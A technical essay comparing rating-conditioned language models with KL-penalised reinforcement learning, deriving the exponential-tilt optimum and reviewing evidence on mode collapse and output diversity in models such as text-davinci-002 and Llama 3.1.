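Rating-conditioning has roughly matched RL at reducing toxicity, changing sentiment, summarising posts and giving answers that GPT-4 rated helpful. It has also roughly matched RL in mathematics, with a language model as judge. The largest model in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines date from 2023 or earlier. None of the comparisons covered the kind of programming work described for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

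A fair test on such tasks would have to use the same model, data and budget for both methods. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows how much the budget can matter, although it compares variants of RL with each other. One variant estimates the value of a partial answer by generating several continuations from it. After the same number of updates, it beat standard GRPO on a small Qwen model. But the continuations made up 91% of the text it generated, and when both methods could generate the same number of tokens, it finished 14.3 percentage points behind. Doubling GRPO's initial learning rate produced nearly all of the early gain that such methods offered. A comparison of conditioning with RL could mislead in the same way if one method generates 96 answers per prompt, or if only one is carefully tuned.

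An easy first step for agents would be to run Zhong and colleagues' labelled model on the same 80 or so tasks with the high label and no RL. A low score would suggest that the labels mainly prepare a model for RL, while a score near 73.75% would mean that plain GRPO had added little to what conditioning could already do.

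## Choosing which ratings to ask for, and when the choice equals RL

Someone who uses a rating-conditioned model has to decide which ratings to ask for. They could always ask for the highest, or they could ask for a mixture, such as a 5 on most requests and a 4 on the rest. With one particular mixture, a perfectly trained conditioned model is the same policy as the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty. The proof is short, but it is much harder to say how close real training comes to that ideal.

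### Splitting a policy into ratings and texts

Let $p_0$ be the base model, and suppose every text $x$ has one fixed rating $r(x)$. Write $p_0(r)$ for the total probability that the base model gives to texts rated $r$. The user picks a target rating distribution $q$, draws a rating from it, and asks the model for a text with that rating. A model that has learned its labels perfectly then generates $x$ with probability

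$$p_q(x) = q(r(x))\,\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(r(x))}.$$

The fraction is the share of $x$ among all texts with the same rating. Two texts with equal ratings therefore keep their relative probabilities, as the liked bakery names did, and only the balance between ratings changes. Dividing both sides by $p_0(x)$ leaves a ratio that depends on the rating alone, so the divergence from the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x p_q(x) \ln \frac{q(r(x))}{p_0(r(x))} = \sum_r q(r) \ln \frac{q(r)}{p_0(r)}.$$

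With a five-point scale, it takes only five terms to work out how far a policy over an astronomical number of texts has moved.

For any policy $\pi$ at all, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(r) \,\|\, p_0(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(x \mid r) \,\|\, p_0(x \mid r)\big)\Big].$$

The first part measures how much the policy changes how often each rating occurs, and the second measures how much it favours some texts over others with the same rating. Favouring one text rated 5 over another increases the KL divergence without raising the average rating, so the best policy under a KL penalty must have the form $p_q$ for some $q$.

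Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, derived this split for agents that collect a return. They maximised the average return under a limit on the KL divergence from the policy that had gathered the data. The solution keeps the data's distribution of behaviour at each return, but multiplies the probability of each return $Z$ by $\exp(Z/\beta)$ and rescales the results. Their algorithm raises the target returns as better data comes in. They replaced the exact target distribution with a normal distribution, and at test time asked for a return one standard deviation above its mean. Although the derivation starts from an RL objective, they reported a significant gap between their method and the best RL algorithms of the time.

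### Four ways to ask

Suppose raters score texts from 1 to 5, and the base model's texts get those ratings with probabilities 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. Their average rating is 2.85. The last column below gives the smallest divergence at which any policy could reach the same average.

| Ratings asked for | Shares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average rating | KL in nats | Least possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
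| As in the base model | 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Only 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Top quarter | 0, 0, 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 4.20 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Best of 4 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.30, 0.50, 0.19 | 3.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 1 | 0.01, 0.06, 0.28, 0.38, 0.26 | 3.82 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

#### One fixed rating

Asking for a single rating $r$ gives a KL divergence from the base model of $\ln(1/p_0(r))$ nats. One text in twenty earns a 5, so asking only for 5s gives a divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Asking only for 4s gives a smaller divergence, but it excludes the 5s as well as the bad texts, so the average rating is lower than when asking for the top quarter, and the divergence is higher.

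#### The top slice

A quantilizer samples from the best-rated fraction $f$ of the base model's texts, in their original proportions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced the idea as Jessica Taylor's error-tolerant framework for software agents. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is $\ln(1/f)$, so sampling from the top quarter gives a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The fraction can include only some of the texts with a given rating. For example, the top tenth contains all the 5s and a quarter of the 4s, which gives an average rating of 4.5 and a divergence of 2.30 nats. With $f = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the base model, and as $f$ shrinks it approaches a system that always picks the highest-rated text.

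When every text has to reach a threshold, the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model keeps the qualifying texts in their original proportions. If those texts have a total base probability of $f$, this policy's divergence is $\ln(1/f)$, and no policy confined to them can have a smaller one. In the discussion under Buck's post, davidad pointed out that minimising KL under such a requirement is equivalent to filtering. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under a certain worst-case limit on harm.

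#### Best-of-n

Best-of-n doesn't need a labelled model. The developer draws $n$ texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest rating. The kept text is rated 4 or below only if all $n$ texts are. For four texts, the probability of this is $0.95^4$, or 0.81, so the chance of getting a 5 is 0.19. In general, if $F(k)$ is the base probability of a rating of $k$ or less, the share of kept texts rated $k$ is $F(k)^n - F(k-1)^n$.

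Researchers often calculate the divergence of best-of-n as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always choosing the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so best-of-n can't exceed that however many samples the developer draws. The formula gives 3.6 nats for 100 samples and grows without limit. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to generate the same text twice among its $n$ samples and no two texts tie. In the five-rating example, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, but the true figure is 0.57 because many of the samples tie. Treating the formula as exact therefore makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

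#### The exponential tilt

The exponential tilt multiplies the base probability of each rating by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales:

$$q(r) = \frac{p_0(r)\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_r p_0(r)\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

With β at 1, each extra rating point multiplies a text's relative probability by 2.72. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and 99.98% of the texts are rated 5. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the one you get by asking only for the top rating. As β grows, it approaches the base model's distribution.

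Best-of-n and the top slice depend only on how the ratings rank the texts, while the tilt depends on their numerical values. If the developer changed the top rating from 5 to 50, best-of-n would choose the same texts as before, but the tilt would generate almost only top-rated text.

### Why RL with a KL penalty ends at the tilt

Applying the tilt to texts directly gives the policy

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

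Taking logarithms and solving for the rating gives $r(x) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective for RL with a KL penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the tilt is the only optimum.

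Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tilt as the posterior. RL with a KL penalty then trains a network to approximate the posterior by minimising a KL divergence, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and uses the equivalence to simulate RL on black-box agents. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the equivalence to complete reasoning attempts.

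A user with a well-trained labelled model could therefore get the ideal RL policy for any β without running RL. For β = 1 in the example, the user would ask for a 5 on 26% of requests, a 4 on 38%, a 3 on 28%, a 2 on 6% and a 1 on 1%. RL with this penalty would also produce bad texts about as often if it reached its optimum, even though asking for one on purpose seems odd.

At β = 1, the average rating minus the KL penalty is 3.35 for the tilt, 2.81 for the top quarter and 2.00 for the request for 5s. The base model scores 2.85, so leaving it unchanged would be better than asking only for 5s. By the equation above, the gap of 1.35 between the tilt and the request for 5s is exactly the KL divergence of the 5s-only distribution from the tilt. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL as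 a measure of RL-based methods. Comparing two trained policies on this score shows which is closer to the ideal, without calculating $Z$.

#### The cheapest way to a given average

The tilt also has the smallest divergence of any policy with the same average rating. If $q$ is a target rating distribution and $q^*$ is the tilt with the same average, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, p_0).$$

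This holds because $\ln(q^*/p_0)$ is $r/\beta$ minus a constant, so its average is the same under $q$ and $q^*$ when their average ratings match. The divergence between $q$ and $q^*$ is wasted because it doesn't raise the average rating. The top quarter has an average rating of 4.2, and a tilt with β at about 0.67 reaches the same average with a divergence from the base model of 0.94 nats instead of 1.39. The top quarter diverges more because it excludes all 3s, the base model's most common texts, yet still contains four times as many 4s as 5s. The tilt's output is 17% 3s, offset by 43% 5s.

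Near-optimal policies have to be close to the tilt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy diverges no further from the base model than the tilt does, and its average rating is lower by $\epsilon$, its divergence from the tilt is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. For example, best-of-4 diverges from the base model by 0.57 nats, and its average rating is 0.06 points lower than that of the tilt with the same divergence, so it is within 0.07 nats of that tilt. The paper also proves that best-of-N and the tilt converge as texts get longer, assuming the model picks each token independently and the reward adds up token by token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the convergence, measured per token, to models in which earlier tokens affect later ones. The number of samples needed grows exponentially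 with length. At 0.01 nats per token, matching the tilt on a 1,000-token answer would take about 22,000 samples.

The tilt may also explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained by their Bayesian view. Anthropic researchers had found that during RLHF, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If the base model's ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a tilt raises the average by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. The gain is then $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so doubling it takes four times the KL divergence. The formula is close even for the five ratings above, where it gives a gain of 0.98 points at β = 1 and the actual gain is 0.97. This is only a candidate explanation, since it assumes that training moves from one tilt to the next and that ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

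In the Nvidia experiment where rating-conditioning beat reward-weighted regression, the two methods had very different targets. With β at 5, the target for reward-weighted regression was a tilt that raises the average score by only about 0.2 standard deviations, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The researchers asked the conditioned model for a score five standard deviations above the mean. The result therefore provides little evidence about which method is better at reaching a given target.

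### Getting the tilt from a single "good" label

A developer can also get the tilt from one label, without asking for a mixture of ratings. Suppose a rater marks each text "good" with a probability proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p_0(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})} = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

because the constant of proportionality cancels. For β = 1 in the five-rating example, the rater could mark every 5 as good, along with 37% of the 4s, 14% of the 3s, 5% of the 2s and 2% of the 1s. Out of 1,000 texts from the base model, about 192 would get the label. Fifty of those would be 5s, which is the same 26% as before. A model trained on these labels and asked for "good" text would have the same target as RL with β at 1.

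In an example from Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and RL with β at 1 has the same optimum as conditioning on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β, which weakens the penalty, raises the probability to a higher power. With β at 0.1, the optimum is what conditioning would give if each text had to pass ten independent checks for offensiveness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a weak penalty as treating the evidence as absolute truth and a strong penalty as giving a modest update.

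Steiner allowed for this in *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* by limiting the claim about lost variety to KL penalties smaller than the one that would make RL a Bayesian update, so the proof is consistent with that claim. The proof shows that the two methods differ partly in how strongly they update the model, and a user can make conditioning update it just as strongly by asking for more extreme ratings.

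If a program only reports pass or fail, choosing the ratings means choosing one number, the share of passes. Every mixture with more passes than the base model is a tilt for some β. Suppose a model solves a coding task 20% of the time. Best-of-4 succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, and so does the tilt with β = 0.57. The two policies are identical, because both leave the relative probabilities of the passing programs unchanged. With β = 0.1, the tilt passes 99.98% of the time, which is nearly the same as asking for a pass. On a single pass/fail task, the shape of the target rating distribution therefore can't distinguish conditioning from RL, and any large difference must come from how training approaches the target.

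### Where the equality stops

The proof shows which policy is best, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues note that in practice best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL than more complicated RL methods. No policy can beat the tilt on that trade-off, so those RL runs must have stopped short of their optimum. The common formula for the KL of best-of-n overstates it, so wherever researchers used that formula, RL's true shortfall was at least as large as it appeared.

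#### RL without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, every policy that generates only top-rated text is optimal, and the update rule determines which one training reaches. Suppose the bakery model has one adjustable score per name, and training follows the plain RL gradient in very small steps. The three liked names all earn a reward of 1, but the model samples "Crumb" and "Early Rise" twice as often as "Flour Hour", so training reinforces them twice as fast.

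| Name | Base model | Conditioned on being liked | RL, once "The Bakery" is down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Crumb | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Early Rise | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Flour Hour | 10% | 20% | 9% |

"Crumb" was twice as likely as "Flour Hour" at first and is now five times as likely, and the ratio will keep growing if training continues. Adding a KL penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to two in this small model, but it might act too late in a real one. davidad worried that, with a reward that depends only on whether a text passes a threshold, the model would collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty had any effect. LawrenceC suggested increasing the penalty.

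Other update rules, such as PPO, which limits each step, stay closer to the tilt. An ideal step would multiply the current policy by $\exp(\eta r)$ for some small $\eta$ and rescale. After $k$ steps, the policy would be the base model multiplied by $\exp(k\eta r)$ and rescaled, which is the tilt with $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten steps would give $\beta = 1$ and twenty would give $\beta = 0.5$. Stopping early would therefore have the same effect as a KL penalty. This fits the observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL. Real updates only approximate the ideal step, and the bakery example shows that a different rule can end up far from the tilt.

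#### Targets the network can't represent

Korbak and colleagues also warn that the tilt may be a distribution that a given network can't produce. In a comment on Buck's post, Sam Marks described a toy model that adds together the outputs of three fixed components. RL can adjust the weight on each component, but no choice of weights reproduces the tilt. Christiano replied that with a KL penalty, RL's result can differ from the tilt only because of a limit like this, which is true if training finds the optimum. Marks thought the problem might be common, since multiplying a pretrained model's distribution by an exponential factor could produce a strange distribution that fine-tuning can't match.

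When the network can't match the target distribution exactly, rating-conditioning and RL produce different approximations, because they minimise the KL divergence with its two distributions in opposite orders. Suppose half of the target is formal letters and half is jokes, and the network can either learn one style well or produce a blend of the two. RL would tend to pick one style and drop the other, while rating-conditioning, which uses next-token training, would tend to cover both and generate some awkward mixtures.

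#### Choosing one token at a time

The tilt is a distribution over complete texts, but a language model has to choose the first token before it knows how the text will end. The tilt's probability for the next token is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{V(x_{\le t})}{V(x_{<t})}, \qquad V(x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta} \,\big|\, x_{\le t}\big].$$

$V$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Suppose the base model opens a proof with one of two methods, each half the time. The safe method always leads to a proof rated 3. The risky method leads to a 1 or a 5 with equal probability, depending on how the model writes the rest. Both methods have an average rating of 3, but with $\beta = 1$, $V$ is 20.1 after the safe opening and 75.6 after the risky one, so the tilted model uses the risky method 79% of the time.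 After that opening, it writes the proof rated 5 with a probability of 98%.

A rating-conditioned model faces the same difficulty. For a requested rating $r$, it has to multiply each token's base probability by

$$\frac{p_0(r \mid x_{\le t})}{p_0(r \mid x_{<t})},$$

so it needs to know how much each token changes the chance of ending up with that rating. Asked for a 5, it should always choose the risky method. Neither method calculates these quantities exactly. A labelled model learns them implicitly from its training text, and an RL policy learns from the rewards of its own samples, so they can make different mistakes while aiming at the same target.

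### Conditioning as a general account of alignment

In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak argues that alignment can be seen as conditioning a model on evidence about what people want. Prompting does this directly, training on "good" and "bad" tags does it through labels, and RLHF does it through a reward. Each stage of training starts from the distribution the previous stage produced, so one stage's posterior is the next one's prior. For example, two stages of RL with KL penalties, run to their optima, would multiply the base model's probabilities by $\exp(r_1/\beta_1)$ and then by $\exp(r_2/\beta_2)$.

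The practical advantage is that developers can separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. When a model behaves badly, they can ask whether the target was wrong or the training missed it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that RL may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward alone makes a model degenerate, while methods that minimise divergence from a target distribution work well without being RL. Their argument supports having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that people should want to keep the base model's proportions.

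Korbak claims only that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", that is, in the ideal case. Korbak distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that the policies developers actually train are best understood as conditional models, and lists as an open problem how different algorithms behave when they approximate such a target.

Buck similarly said in the 2022 discussion that he did not want to claim that RL with a KL penalty produces the same policies as conditioning. He agreed that RL and best-of-n differ because RL can move further from the base model on some prompts than on others. Suppose that on a second prompt the same five probabilities belong to ratings of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Best-of-4 still has a KL divergence of 0.57 nats from the base model, because the order hasn't changed. The tilt with β at 1 has a divergence of only about 0.005 nats, since there is hardly any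 reward to gain. To match RL on both prompts, a user of a labelled model would need a different target rating distribution for each. If the label comes between the prompt and the answer in the training text, the model's probabilities for the labels show how the base model tends to score on that prompt, and the user can tilt those probabilities.

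## How much variety each method keeps in text

Steiner's first argument was that conditioning keeps the variety of the training text, while RL with a weak KL penalty removes it. For ideal models, whether this holds depends on how finely the ratings distinguish between good answers. Real models lose more variety than ideal ones would, and some lose it even without RL.

### Two answers to one request

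Suppose a base model answers a request in one of two ways, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If both answers have the same rating, conditioning on that rating keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, and so does ideal RL with a KL penalty of any size. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the rule for any two answers under the ideal RL policy $\pi^*$, which is the exponential tilt:

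$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the rarer answer scores 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, RL multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so the model gives that answer 94% of the time. If β is about 0.23, the two terms cancel and the model gives each answer half the time. The table shows how often each kind of model gives the rarer answer.

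| Training | Same rating | Rarer answer scores 0.5 higher | Commoner answer scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal RL, β = 1 | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Ideal RL, β = 0.1 | 10% | 94% | 0.07% |
| Conditioning on the higher rating | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| RL with no penalty | anything from 0% to 100% | 100% | 0% |

Conditioning on one exact rating reduces variety more drastically than penalised RL, because it keeps variety only among answers that share a label. How much it keeps therefore depends heavily on the range of scores each label covers. A reward model will rarely give two good answers exactly the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that in penalised RL with β at 0.001, a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about $10^{43}$. If a developer sorts answers into five levels, with the top level covering scores from 0.8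 to 1, answers scoring 0.85 and 0.95 share a label, and a conditioned model keeps their ratio at 9 to 1.

Steiner's claim is therefore right when the labels are coarse and the penalty is weak. But a developer could round the rewards to five levels before running RL, and the ideal policy would then keep the ratio too. Pass/fail rewards are already this coarse. If RL still loses variety with such rewards, the cause must be either a base model that already strongly favors some outputs or training that doesn't reach the ideal policy.

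### Training that overshoots

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to randomly generate either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several strengths of KL penalty, all but one of the ordinary RL runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain those runs, since the ideal policy would keep it, but not the runs that settled on 2. When two answers are rated equally, the ideal policy never favours the one the base model was less likely to give.

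*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the problem comes from the pressure created by maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The same pressure widened the lead of "Crumb" over "Flour Hour" in the bakery example. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. A correct answer that the model gives 10% of the time then receives ten times the usual reward, which offsets its rarity.

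GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus for good answers that the base model rarely gives. If the base model gives two equally rated answers at a ratio of 9 to 1 and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets an extra 0.22, which makes the two equally likely under the ideal policy. In many runs with this bonus, the model generated 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the task. Both remedies are meant to produce more variety than conditioning, which would keep the ratio at 9 to 1. Someone who wants rare good answers as often as common ones would do better with modified RL, or would have to rebalance the labelled data.

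### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In a comment on Steiner's post, a reader objected that one of the best-known cases of mode collapse came from a model trained by imitation. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) had described its behaviour. It was written by janus, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

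When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. In one test janus rewrote the second sentence of the reply, and the model still ended with the same sentence, word for word. Raising the temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, barely changed the replies at 1.4 and turned them into nonsense at 1.9.

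janus had blamed RLHF, and had to correct the post after learning that OpenAI had not used it for this model. A comment on janus's *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* passes on OpenAI's description of the method, called FeedME. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Since this has nearly the same target as conditioning on the top rating, the reader argued that if Steiner were right, text-davinci-002 should be far more varied than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO.

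Steiner replied that fine-tuning a model on its own rated outputs might amount to a step of RL. The reader saw no reason to think so, apart from a wish to rescue the original hunch, and suspected that the cause was too much fine-tuning. Steiner found few details in what OpenAI had released, but one remark said that a model had begun to overfit after one pass through its data and that OpenAI had kept training it because its test score was still improving. Steiner also said that the experiments closest to the proposal were on narrow tasks such as chess, and acknowledged never having seen anyone check those models for mode collapse.

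A remark by Jan Leike of OpenAI, also quoted under janus's update, weakens the objection. He said the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few, if any, from base models. If one of those earlier models answered "97" to most requests for a random number, labellers would see nothing wrong with any single "97", and a model trained on the samples would learn the habit. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders can't tell whether RLHF was the original cause.

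The episode does suggest that, in practice, conditioning can't restore variety if the rated text comes from a model that has already lost it.

Other researchers at Conjecture then compared the models directly. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they reported that the preference for 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the two trained models. They suggested that the KL penalty had protected text-davinci-003, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

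A commenter who had written a lot of poetry with these models disagreed, reporting that text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card verse while text-davinci-002 switched topics and forms easily. The researchers had measured the spread of probabilities one token at a time, and the commenter argued that this can miss a collapse in what the text is about. The commenter gave an example from Paul Christiano that appears in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and its text always ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt, although the words leading there could vary as much as usual.

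### Measurements on open models

Llama 3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released the base model and several groups have trained it further. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base model with four trained versions. Three come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, the first after supervised fine-tuning, the second after DPO and the third after RL. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling.

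West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. By a standard statistical measure, the trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. Of the four trained versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest to even. Meta's Instruct model was the furthest and answered "7" most of the time, although its training recipe has no RL stage. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

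They also had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that could read each model's probabilities and choose the best counter-move, so a predictable model would lose. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
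| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, up to DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe with RL | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the hiding game, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about half of the drop between the base model and the full Tülu recipe. DPO accounted for most of the rest, and the RL stage changed little. This is some evidence against the view that RL is what removes variety. RLHF could still reduce it, because DPO also learns from human or model preferences and its ideal solution is the same tilt as RLHF's. The supervised stage imitates chosen answers without conditioning on a rating, so its result doesn't show how much variety a rating-conditioned model would keep.

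Other studies do find that preference training removes more variety than supervised training alone. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF worked better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied output. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* used models to simulate groups of people, for instance by asking the models which colours they associate with words. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally gave answers that were about as varied as those of their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, or less varied, and no model's answers were as varied as people's.

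The size of the loss also depends on how you measure variety. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests with GRPO and a reward model, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.41 to 0.50, but its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of functionally different answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error.

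A drop in variety also doesn't always mean that something useful was lost. A base model's answers differ partly because some of them don't address the question. And if a trained model lists three points in each reply, its replies will look more alike than those of a model that makes one point per reply.

### When raters prefer the familiar

Variety can also disappear because of what raters like. West and Potts ran small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models per contest. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. People's overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A model asked for highly rated poems will therefore tend to write pleasant ones, whether it learned from labels or from rewards.

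Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call a related tendency typicality bias: people rate familiar text more highly than equally good text that is less familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which both answers to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. The answer to which a base model gave a higher probability per token tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and the result held for two different base models. They write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text, with a weight $\alpha$:

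$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y).$$

The ideal RL policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the base probabilities to a power above 1, which favours answers that were already common. If two equally good answers start at 9 to 1, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ (an exponent of 2) and about 31 billion to 1 when $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ (an exponent of 11). A weak KL penalty can therefore turn raters' mild preference for familiar answers into complete collapse, even if the reward model predicts their ratings perfectly.

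Zhang and colleagues did not test rating-conditioning, but it would learn from the same ratings. Suppose raters give the top mark to the familiar answer 60% of the time and to the unusual one 30% of the time. Conditioning on the top mark doubles the ratio of familiar to unusual answers, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. If RL gives a reward of 1 for a top mark and 0 otherwise, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.3, and with β at 0.1 the ratio becomes about 181 to 1. Conditioning loses less variety here because it weights each answer by its chance of a top mark, while a small β magnifies the difference in average reward. With β above about 0.43, RL would lose less variety than conditioning.

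A trained model keeps much of its variety, and users can recover it by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response. They score variety by how much the responses differ in meaning, with a maximum of 100. Across several commercial and open models, the new request raised the average score from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. Human judges also found the responses more varied.

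Asking for probabilities may add little variety. Requests without them scored 58.8 for five jokes and 18.3 for five poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. In one test, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, and its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. If users can get a varied list from an RL-trained model just by asking, developers have less reason to adopt a new training method to increase variety.

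### What is known about conditioned models

There is little direct evidence on rating-conditioned models. In the toxicity experiment where Quark slightly outperformed PPO, Lu and colleagues also measured the fraction of two-word sequences in each model's continuations that were distinct. It was 0.85 for the original GPT-2 and 0.80 for both Quark and PPO, which doesn't support Steiner's prediction. But Quark is closer to RL than what Steiner proposed. Counting word pairs also wouldn't detect repetitive plots, such as a model ending every story with a wedding.

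Nobody seems to have compared the range of ideas in a rating-conditioned model with that of an RL policy at the same average rating. The test with 1 and 2 would be an easy place to start. A developer could sample the base model, label each output as correct or incorrect, train on the labelled text, and ask for correct outputs. If the model kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s while RL runs collapsed, that would be good evidence for Steiner's claim.

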